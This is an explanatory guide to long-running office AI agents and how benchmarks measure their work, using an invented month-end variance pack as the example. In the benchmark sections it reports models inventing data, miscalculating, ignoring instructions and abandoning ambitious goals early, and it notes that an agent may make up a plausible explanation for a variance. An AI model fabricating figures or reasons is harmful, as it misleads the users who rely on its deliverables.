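# AI agents that work for hours and return office documents: what they do reliably, how to supervise them and how to check the result

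## What these products are and how a multi-hour run works

An office agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, works on it for minutes or hours, and returns finished files such as a spreadsheet, a report or a slide deck. Its core is a large language model, the same kind of system that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all released such agents during 2026, aimed at people in finance, sales, law and marketing who do not program.

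In an invented example, an analyst has to explain at the end of each month why twelve departments spent more or less than their budgets. She gives the agent the twelve departmental ledgers and asks for a variance pack, made up of a workbook of 400 figures, a ten-slide deck and a two-page memo. Her instruction, the ledgers and her conditions for a good result together form the *brief*. A *run* is one attempt by the agent, from receiving the brief to returning the files, and those files are the *deliverable*.

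### Agent, chatbot and coding agent

A language model by itself produces only text, so it cannot open a ledger. OpenAI explains to developers that the model can only propose a command, and that other software has to execute it, return the result to the model, and repeat the process until the task is complete. This software, called the *harness*, also gives the model tools (files, code, a browser), memory and permissions.

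Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of the research, put the arrangement into two lines of notation:

(T, E₀) → (τ, E, O)

S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

The model and harness start with a task T and a workspace in state E₀, and produce a sequence of actions and feedback τ, a changed workspace E and an outcome O. Verification V then assesses all of this against the task and yields a judgment S. In the analyst's case, T is her brief, E₀ is the folder with twelve ledgers in it, E is the same folder afterwards, and O is the pack. She can follow τ through the *trace*, the record of steps that the product shows her. The notation mostly just labels the parts, but it makes clear how little of them a finished file contains. A manager who opens only the deck has only O, and cannot tell whether a department spent nothing or the agent never opened its ledger.

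By this definition, agents and chatbots differ by degree. Xu and colleagues count even a question-answering system as a work agent in the minimal case, where the harness only assembles the question and returns the answer. In practice, people distinguish the two by the kind of job. A job that takes one prompt and one answer doesn't need an agent, according to Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight*. Microsoft recommends its chat product for quick answers, a specialised agent for a narrow, repeated task, and its office agent for work that spans several steps and applications. The variance pack is a job for an agent by either test, since it requires opening twelve files, reconciling them, and producing three documents that are consistent with one another.

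The distinction between office agents and coding agents is even less sharp, because the office products grew out of coding agents. Anthropic sold Claude Code to software developers, who soon used it for almost everything else, and Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes the office version as built on the same foundations. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) says he had for some time called Claude Code a "general agent" in disguise, because running code can accomplish nearly any task on a computer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also spread beyond programming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in July 2026, of whom over 1 million used it for work outside software development.

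Finished office work is checked differently from finished code. Xu and colleagues contrast two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). SWE-bench, for programming, runs tests on the software that the agent has modified, while PresentBench, for slides, has another model go through a checklist. Software tests can detect a failure in seconds without a person involved, but no comparable test exists for whether a memo gives the right reason for an overspend.

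### From January to November 2026

The idea is older than the current products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published on 17 July, announced a model with its own computer that could analyse three competitors and make a slide deck. Agents of that generation were poor at long-running tasks. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), automated tasks in the agent mode of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, tended to stop after a few minutes.

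Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, according to its *Introducing Labs* (2026). At first, only Mac users on the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use it. Anthropic extended it to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January, to business plans a week later and to Windows on 10 February. Web and phone versions followed on 7 July, as Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects* (2026) reports.

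Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March. It built the product in close collaboration with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, had it from 30 March, and all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers could buy it from 16 June, when Microsoft published *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). At that point it ran on Anthropic's models, and Frontier members could also use one of OpenAI's.

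OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July with the model GPT-5.6 and has since moved it to GPT-6. The current product page, *ChatGPT Work*, lists it for every plan on Mac and Windows desktops, and for Plus and higher plans on the web and on phones.

From September, the makers added agents that start work without a brief. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*), a few weeks after Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and does research unprompted through read-only connections. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, for individual subscribers only (Anthropic, 2026, release notes). Duet checks a user's email, calendar and other accounts every few hours and gets in touch when something needs attention (The Indian Express, *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal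 AI agent*). In November, the search company Perplexity launched Teammates, which Kanchwala (2026) compares with Dots and Duet in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. Microsoft announced Autopilot on 17 November (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). It can watch message channels and follow up emails without a prompt (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt*).

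Xu and colleagues use the term *work persistence* for what separates these agents from the earlier products. Some responsibilities end when the agent delivers its work, while others continue across later events. The agent's part in the variance pack ends once it delivers three files, but a responsibility to watch the ledgers for odd postings would continue all month. The newer agents still depend on the older kind of run, since a Dot carries out its tasks through ChatGPT Work or Codex, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026).

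### One run of the variance pack

Microsoft's support article *Get started with Cowork* (2026, revised in June) describes what a Copilot Cowork user sees at each stage. The other products differ more in their buttons than in the order of these stages.

The analyst starts by typing her brief, up to 16,000 characters, and attaching the ledgers, which then appear in an input folder at the side of the screen. In Claude Cowork, she would instead give the agent access to a folder on her computer. The agent may ask a question, for example whether "budget" means the one approved in January or the one revised in June. She can pick one of the suggested answers, write her own, or press Skip. If she skips, the agent continues without her answer and still puts one of the two budgets in the pack.

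The agent breaks the job into subtasks: open the ledgers, match their account codes, compute the variances, build the workbook, draft the memo and lay out the slides. When Copilot Cowork reaches each kind of work, such as handling Excel or PowerPoint files, it loads a *skill*, a packaged set of instructions for that work. A progress bar shows the percentage of tasks complete, and the log beneath it is the trace. The analyst can send further messages while the agent works, and can pause or cancel the run.

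**Reading.** The agent reads the attached files and may also search other systems, such as email, shared drives and customer databases, through what Anthropic calls connectors and OpenAI calls plugins. Microsoft warns that searches across an organisation can return incomplete results when the source data is out of date or missing from the index. An agent looking for the current budget may therefore find last year's.

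**Writing the files.** An agent can make a workbook in two ways. It can write a short program that opens all twelve ledgers, adds up the postings by department and account, and saves the result as an Excel file. Or it can click, type and move files in the user's own applications, which OpenAI calls Computer Use. The program is the better choice for the variance pack because it treats every ledger alike and a colleague can run it again, although a mistake in one line will affect all twelve departments. Computer Use is worthwhile when there is no other way to get data from an old accounting system.

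**Approval points.** Before Copilot Cowork sends an email, posts a message or schedules a meeting, it stops and shows a preview. The analyst can approve, cancel, or choose "Always allow", which skips the question for similar actions during the rest of the conversation. Anthropic also promises that Claude will ask before "any significant actions". Microsoft's examples are all actions that affect other people. They don't include decisions such as putting a missing account code under Travel, so the analyst could check every approval request carefully and never see that decision, even though it may matter more to the pack than any email.

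**The agent's own check.** Xu and colleagues count verification during the run as a core capability of a work agent. The agent inspects what it has made and uses the result to decide what to do next. It can recompute the totals, reopen the workbook to look for broken formulas, or compare the slides with the sheet. These checks catch slips but are much weaker against misunderstandings. An agent that mistook the revised budget for the approved one will recompute every variance from the revised budget and find that everything agrees. OpenAI's Auto-review has a different purpose. A second model looks at important actions before they happen, to stop the agent from sharing sensitive information without authority.

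When the run ends, the finished files appear in an output folder and the task's status changes to Done. The analyst can preview the memo and the deck inside the conversation. Microsoft doesn't list Excel workbooks among the file types that can be previewed, so she has to separately open the workbook, the only file that holds all 400 figures.

### The context window

A model keeps no memory of its own between steps of a run. At each step, the harness combines the brief, the record so far and the latest tool output into one text, which the model reads before proposing the next action. The *context window* is the maximum length of this text.

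A run of several hours can produce more text than fits in the model's context window. Every file the agent opens, command it runs, error message it receives and attempt it abandons adds to the record of the session. When the record no longer fits, the harness has to leave something out. A common solution is to have the model summarise the earlier part of the session and continue from the summary.

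A summary drops detail, and in accounting work that detail may be essential to an instruction. Suppose that ten minutes into the run the analyst writes that a $48,000 relocation cost in Facilities belongs in this month's variance but should stay out of the year-end forecast. Two hours later, the summary reads "exclude relocation cost". The agent then leaves the cost out of both, and the Facilities slide looks normal. Summaries can lose exceptions to a rule in this way, along with exact figures and the reasons for abandoning an earlier approach.

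Information in a file is safer, because the agent can open the file again. A total that it wrote into the workbook 20 minutes into the run will still be there at minute 200. Instructions are also safer in a file. If an analyst puts the relocation rule in a text file next to the ledgers, the agent can at least reread it. Anthropic also lets users attach standing instructions to a folder, which apply whenever Claude works in it.

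The limited window also means that an agent can "read" the ledgers without the model seeing every line. Twelve ledgers of 5,000 lines each come to 60,000 lines, and an agent that uses its context sparingly will not load them all. It runs a program that adds them up, and the model reads the twelve totals and perhaps the first few rows of each file. This is sensible and probably makes the sums more accurate. But a credit note entered with the wrong sign on line 4,100 will never reach the model unless the program checks for such errors.

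### Where the run takes place

Copilot Cowork works in Microsoft's cloud, so a run continues after the user shuts her laptop. But it cannot open files stored on her device, only those in OneDrive, SharePoint and other connected services. It also cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint.

Claude Cowork, by contrast, began by working in a folder on the user's own computer. At launch, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that there was always some chance it would misread an instruction. The product has since expanded beyond the user's computer. Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents*, a consumer guide, describes sessions that a user starts on a computer, steers from the web and checks from a phone, with scheduled tasks running in the cloud.

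On the web, ChatGPT Work can use uploaded files, web pages and connected tools. In the desktop app, it may also work with files, applications and browsers on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*, which is addressed to schools and universities. Administrators get different controls for the web and desktop versions.

The choice affects which version of the ledgers the agent uses, as well as whether the analyst has to leave a computer on overnight. If she uploads the ledgers at noon and a colleague corrects one on the shared drive at four, the agent keeps working from the noon copy. If she points it at the live folder, it may pick up the correction, or it may read a ledger that the colleague is still editing. A mistaken command during a local run could also damage her original files. She can avoid both problems by copying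 the folder before the run and giving the agent the copy.

### What the makers claim

OpenAI says that in its own finance department, ChatGPT Work "reduced month-end close and forecasting from days to hours" by helping staff find source data, move it into spreadsheets, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results. Those tasks are very nearly the analyst's whole job. OpenAI published no data or method with the claim. It does not say how many closes it compared, how many hours they took before and after, whether those hours include the time people spent checking, or how many corrections they made later. The claim may well be true, but a finance department inside the company that builds the tool is about as favourable a setting as one could find.

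Most of the other claims are also anecdotes chosen by the sellers. On OpenAI's product page, a manager at Virgin Atlantic says that a competitor analysis that would take weeks now takes hours. At the launch, OpenAI showed a folder of documents and three open browser tabs turning into a slide deck, which took about 90 seconds according to firesidealpha's *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*. Microsoft describes a sales lead who finished a week of manual review in one morning, and its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes finance teams turning forecasts from several workbooks into a "board-ready variance memo". These anecdotes make it plausible that the agents can do such work, but they don't show how often the agents succeed.

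Microsoft published a method for one claim, that Copilot Cowork costs 30 to 40 percent less per prompt than Claude Cowork. Its staff compared 125 runs across 12 prompts in June 2026, with the same Anthropic model in both products. They calculated Copilot Cowork's cost from internal logs and Claude Cowork's from Anthropic's public developer rates. Microsoft did not report whether the two products returned equally good files.

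The company also gives conflicting descriptions of what the customer receives. In its sales announcement, it says Cowork returns "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation". In a support article from the same month, it tells users to treat the documents as drafts and warns that complex tasks with many dependencies "might not always complete as expected". The support article is the better guide for anyone who has to hand in a variance pack. OpenAI similarly advises newcomers to begin with a task they already know well, and its first example is a month-end budget variance. Someone who has prepared the pack by hand for years has a fair chance of noticing when a figure is wrong.

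Measuring a success rate requires a standard and a count of the runs that meet it. The standard is usually a *rubric*, a list of separate requirements against which a person, a program or another model scores the deliverable. A rubric for the variance pack might require that total spending in the workbook equal the total in the ledgers, that the memo explain every variance above 10 percent, and that the deck and the workbook give the same figure for each department. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that meet a benchmark's full standard of success. OpenAI and Microsoft gave neither a rubric nor a pass rate with their stories of finished work. A rubric score and a pass rate can differ widely, so readers need to know which one a source reports. If ten runs each satisfy 19 of 20 requirements, the average rubric score is 95 percent, but the pass rate is zero if the benchmark requires all 20.

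## Choosing a task: how often the returned work is good enough

An agent's *acceptance rate* is the share of its deliverables that judges consider at least as good as a professional's work on the same task. This rate varies widely between tests, even for a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on a test called GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it scored 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects. The analyst with her twelve ledgers needs to know what work the testers set and how they judged it before she can use either number.

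### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of paid computer work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. The agent receives a request, often with reference files, and returns a finished file. One task, shown in the *GDPval* slides from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is to turn a Word document and screenshots into a branded PDF guide for the concierges of a golf club in Hawaii.

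For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the model's file with the professional's. The files were unlabelled, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which gave nine comparisons per model on each task. The experts could probably still recognise some of the models' files by their style, since Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

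Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the time. The top score in the ICLR slides was about 74 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, attribute that score to GPT-5.2 Pro and split it into 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. OpenAI's later table lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9 percent, GPT-5.4 at 83.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells as the stronger version, scored lower than ordinary GPT-5.5, at 82.3 percent, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results tables on its September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and none of these scores covers OpenAI's current models.

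The score of 84.9 percent comes from experts comparing each file with one professional's attempt, so it is not the percentage of files that were correct. The professional's attempt may have had faults too. If the analyst's own pack contains a wrong figure in some months, an agent's pack with a wrong figure could tie with it. Patwardhan and colleagues also found only 71 percent agreement between human graders, so the verdict on any single file depends partly on who grades it.

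The experts' written reasons are more useful for choosing a task than the overall score. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

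Some of the formatting faults were easy to remove. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to check its work and to look at its files as images. The model then inspected its files this way in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64 percent, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. But the experiment shows that a model can score low because it didn't check its work, and not only because it lacks ability.

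Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs newer models on OpenAI's tasks as GDPval-AA. It compares the models' files with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the November 2026 table of its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the top three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82 percent of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600. As Brand and Burnham point out, GDPval-AA leaves out the human files, so its ratings help the analyst choose between models but don't show whether any of them is good enough.

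A newer model isn't always better at a given kind of office work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA. It scored about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, a test with multi-week projects and thousands of source files. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped before fully polishing the files.

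### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that people had already completed. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, along with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project had taken the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

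For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4 percent agreement among them. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but switched to an overall judgement after finding that a design could meet all the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards.

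At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. In the July 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Cowork, one of the office products, had reached 4.17 percent.

Fable 5's score is also quoted as 16.1 percent, for instance in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1 percent therefore corresponds to 35 accepted projects, which would be 14.6 percent of all 240 if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety's post and Scale Labs' leaderboard now give 15.8 percent, which corresponds to 38 acceptances out of 240. Evaluators may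 have scored the missing projects since, although neither organisation explains the change. The difference has no practical importance, but 15.8 percent is the better figure to quote because it is the organisers' current one.

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 percent. The agents in the first round had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour to work. In the July round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The July results therefore don't measure how well an office product does when someone types one request and accepts the first result.

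For the analyst, the main problem with the index is its mix of projects, which includes 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and music arrangements. Scale Labs found that early agents failed most often because the work was of amateur quality (45.6 percent of failures) or incomplete (35.7 percent). Their few successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The last two are office tasks, which suggests that 15.8 percent is too low for a memo or a workbook. But the best agent at launch had succeeded on only six projects, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

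### Agents' Last Exam

In Agents' Last Exam, a project led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, a program grades the result by comparing it with a hidden reference answer. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and 19 of the tasks are in business and finance. In one of these, the agent must turn a company's annual report into structured financial data and check it against the original. Other tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing brain scans, are far from office work.

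The organisers publish both a pass rate and a score with partial credit for each model. These were the leaders in the table as it stood in November 2026:

| Model | Pass rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

With 122 tasks, the pass rates work out to 56 completed tasks for Gemini 4 Carbon and 52 for GPT-6 Astra, so their ranking depends on a difference of four tasks. The gap between the columns is more informative. If a completed task earns full marks, the 66 tasks that Gemini 4 Carbon failed must have earned an average of about 58 percent, so many of them were partly finished. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's failed tasks averaged only about 26 percent.

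The organisers replace the public tasks about every six months, so scores from different editions aren't comparable. OpenAI's launch page gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which matches neither of the model's figures in the v1.1 table. OpenAI doesn't state the edition beside the number or label it as a pass rate or a partial score. Anyone who compared the 59.3 with the 42.6 would wrongly conclude that Astra had become worse.

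Snorkel AI also publishes results for MBABench 2.0, a test much closer to the analyst's workbook. In each of its 101 tasks, the agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra in Codex has the best pass rate, 15.8 percent (16 tasks). In ChatGPT, the same model passed 7.9 percent (8 tasks). The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the harness may matter as much as the model. Someone using an office product could get noticeably worse results than the published best.

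### OmegaUse-OfficeVal

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of ordinary office work so far. The team, from the Chinese company Baidu, collected 1,715 requests from practitioners and narrowed them to 100 tasks that a manager might give to a junior employee or an intern. The tasks took people 2.32 hours on average. Almost all of the required files are Word documents, PowerPoint decks or Excel workbooks.

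The scoring is strict, and it works in two stages. A program first checks whether the files open and whether a person could edit and use them. If any of these checks fails, the task scores zero. The program then goes through about 20 items per task, adding points for completed requirements and subtracting points for damage that the user would have to repair:

Score = U × max(0, Σ w·I) / S⁺

U is 1 if the files pass every usability check and 0 otherwise. Each item has a weight w, which is positive for a requirement and negative for damage, and I is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't. S⁺ is the total number of points available for the requirements. Suppose the variance pack had 20 requirements worth one point each. An agent that met 14 but overwrote two columns of budget figures, losing two points for each, would score (14 − 4) / 20, or 50 percent. If the workbook didn't open, the agent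 would score zero.

The best of the five models, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91 out of 100, against a human baseline of 27.79. That baseline is the better of at least two people's attempts at each task, so a typical single attempt by a person would have scored lower. The people were junior workers with an incentive to do well, and they scored zero on 29 percent of the tasks. Among the models, Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of zeros, at 38 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 50 percent and MiniMax M3 had 51 percent. Since the tasks were ordinary office work, the scoring is evidently harsh, and the comparison between people and models is more informative than either score alone.

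Zhou and colleagues didn't test any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the models they did test quickly became outdated. For example, they tested Kimi K2.6, whose successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matches Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. The best agents available in November 2026 would very likely score higher than 17.91, but nobody has published how much higher.

Zhou and colleagues compared writing code with operating applications on screen by giving Kimi K2.6 three different sets of tools. It scored 14.41 with code only, 13.77 with both code and screen control, and 0.78 with screen control only. Clicking through a long job gives the agent many chances to hit the wrong cell or menu, and the errors accumulate.

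The order changed on short office exercises from OSWorld, a test of computer use, where the combination scored 77.58, screen control alone 68.90 and code alone 55.62. Newer models are also better at operating a screen, and OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on a set of longer OSWorld workflows. The gap on office files may have narrowed since, but a job that the agent can do entirely with code still looks like the safer choice.

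### DeliverBench

The tests so far treat each task separately, but the analyst's workbook, deck and memo have to agree with one another. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects, including a financial due diligence, an audit and a refinancing. The projects contain 150 subtasks in total. New documents and client comments arrive as the agent works, and it has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them.

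Liu and colleagues scored each subtask when the agent handed it in, and the whole package at the end. Claude Opus 5's final packages had the highest average score, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol's at 63.7. With a pass mark of 90 points, the best system passed half of its subtasks and no other passed more than 36 percent.

All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. The final package has its own rubric, so part of the drop may come from harder requirements. But Liu and colleagues found contradictions in the files. In one package, the closing memo and the task register gave different accounts of what was holding up the project. In another, a design decision that the client had replaced was still active in the register. The equivalent in a variance pack would be a ledger correction that appears in the workbook but not on slide seven.

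### Why the figures differ so much

| Test | Who judges | What counts | Best score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts | As good as a professional's file | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators | A reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | Scale Labs |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A program | Every requirement met | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Snorkel AI |
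| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | A program | Requirements met, minus damage | 17.91 of 100 (GLM-5.2) | Zhou and colleagues |
| DeliverBench | Rubrics written with experts | Requirements met across linked files | 65.0 of 100 (Claude Opus 5) | Liu and colleagues |

The difference in file types probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent and its 6.3 percent. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the output is usually an Office file that a model can produce with code. A 3D model of a ring, by contrast, requires specialised software and visual judgement of shape. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally worse at tasks involving images, video and sound than at text tasks. They also suspect that the software in the early Remote Labor Index runs held the agents back, since Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers.

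Results also depend on what the judges are asked to decide. A GDPval expert picks the better of two files, so a model's file with a small defect can still win if the other file has defects too. A Remote Labor Index evaluator decides whether a client would accept the work, and one visible defect can be enough to reject it. The Center for AI Safety describes a ring by Fable 5 that was much better than earlier models' attempts but had crude, rounded prongs, and concludes that a client would not accept it. A manager reading the variance pack is in a position similar to the Remote Labor Index evaluator's, because she has no second pack to compare it with and will send it back if the Facilities total is wrong.

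Partial credit can greatly change the score for the same work. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 percent with partial credit, which reflects how much of the work was done, and 45.9 percent without it, which reflects whether someone can use the files as they are. Both scores come from the same runs on the same tasks.

Acceptance rates also depend on whether a person or a model judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts matched people's on older models. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25 percent. For Opus 4.8, its acceptance rate was more than twice the human one. The rates were too high partly because the judge didn't reliably open files in the right software. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom along with a malformed 3D model, and a judge has to open the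 3D file to notice the flaw. A high score from an automated judge is hard to trust unless people have checked the same judge on the same generation of models.

Differences in the input files are harder to allow for. In GDPval, the agent gets the documents it needs and little else. Brand and Burnham contrast this with Mercor's APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work whose folders also contain duplicates and half-finished work for other clients. In February 2026, the best score was 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 74 percent on GDPval, even though the APEX tasks take people only about two hours. Messy folders can't explain the whole difference, because Mercor's task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models and graded them against a rubric. But Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse on GDPval when the request contained less context.

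### Whether the tests overstate or understate readiness

Brand and Burnham argue that even a very high score on these tests would not show that an agent can do a whole job. They reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three, somebody has already done the difficult work of defining the task, and the agent receives one written request, works alone and hands in one set of files. A real employee has to find out what the manager wants, ask for missing documents, respond to comments and follow company policies that aren't in the request. The testers have also removed confidential details that may have made the original data more complicated.

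A few GDPval tasks have also become easier since they were written. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent assume a date that has since passed. An agent asked to forecast the first half of 2025, for example, can search the web for what happened. This raises scores slightly.

They still expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, and they compare the likely effect to what has happened in programming, where people spend less time writing code and more time assigning and checking work. On this view, an agent that scored 100 percent on GDPval would still need the analyst to decide what belongs in the pack and verify the result. DeliverBench supports this argument, since its projects have changing inputs and linked files, and the best system averaged only 65 points on the final package.

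The tests may also understate how useful agents are. In most of them, the agent can't ask questions and nobody corrects it partway through. This makes the tasks cleaner than real work, but it also removes the help a real user would give. A user who sees the wrong budget in the trace can point it out in ten seconds, whereas in a benchmark the run continues and fails.

Strict standards also give no credit for unfinished work, which is often useful in an office. A workbook that gets eleven of twelve departments right fails a test that requires all twelve, but it may save the analyst most of a day. In scenarios that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated, experts could save time by letting a model try first and doing the task themselves if the result was unsatisfactory. The human scores on OmegaUse-OfficeVal also suggest that imperfect work can be useful, since people often hand in imperfect documents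 and their colleagues fix them.

Which argument is stronger depends on how easy the faults are to find. If the analyst knows that the error is in the Facilities department, she can correct it in minutes, and the partial score is a fair guide to how much work the agent has saved her. If she knows only that four of the 400 figures are wrong, she may have to check all of them, which would use up much of the time saved, and the pass rate is then a better guide. Most faults in a logo or slide layout are visible at a glance, but a wrong spreadsheet total is not, so the pass rate deserves more weight for the workbook than for the deck.

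### What to expect for the variance pack

None of these tests includes a month-end variance pack, so the analyst has to rely on the closest tests available. For the memo and the deck, that is GDPval, which covers accountants and financial analysts and mostly involves Office files. Its scores suggest that a good model's memo and slides will usually look at least as good as a colleague's, as long as the brief contains everything the agent needs.

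An error-free workbook is less likely. On full-credit tests, the best agents passed 45.9 percent of varied professional tasks and 15.8 percent of tasks that involved building a financial model. A variance workbook is simpler than most financial models because it consists largely of sums and subtractions that a short program can do exactly, so the analyst might do considerably better than 15.8 percent. But the published results don't justify assuming that all 400 figures are right, and DeliverBench gives her another reason to compare the workbook with the slides and the memo.

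The ledgers show that Facilities spent $48,000 more than planned, but the reason may be a relocation that people discussed only in a meeting. An agent that doesn't know the reason may leave it out or make up a plausible one. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, so its high scores don't show how well agents do them. The analyst could give the agent her notes on the large variances, or she could write the explanations herself and leave the tables to the agent.

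She can also run a small test by giving the agent the ledgers and budget from a month she has already closed and comparing its pack with the one her manager approved. The approved pack must not be in the folder, or the agent may copy it. This test would tell her more about her own accounts, templates and product than any published score, but one month is only one run, and the agent may do worse on the next.

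## Choosing a task: how length and repetition change the odds

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how hard a task it can do, although makers advertise agents that work for hours. A program can add up 60,000 ledger lines in seconds, while an agent that cannot open one damaged file may spend an hour trying. Researchers therefore measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. If the variance pack takes the analyst two working days, it is a 16-hour task, even if the agent returns it in 40 minutes.

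A long run can also end in poor work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their model budget unspent, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, so the remaining days helped little.

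### Compounding error

Agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR is a research non-profit in California that tests AI models. The simplest explanation is that every extra step is another chance to fail:

success = sⁿ

Here s is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 90 percent of the time. If each of the 400 figures in the analyst's workbook were a separate step, an agent with 99.9 percent accuracy per step would have a 67 percent chance of getting them all right.

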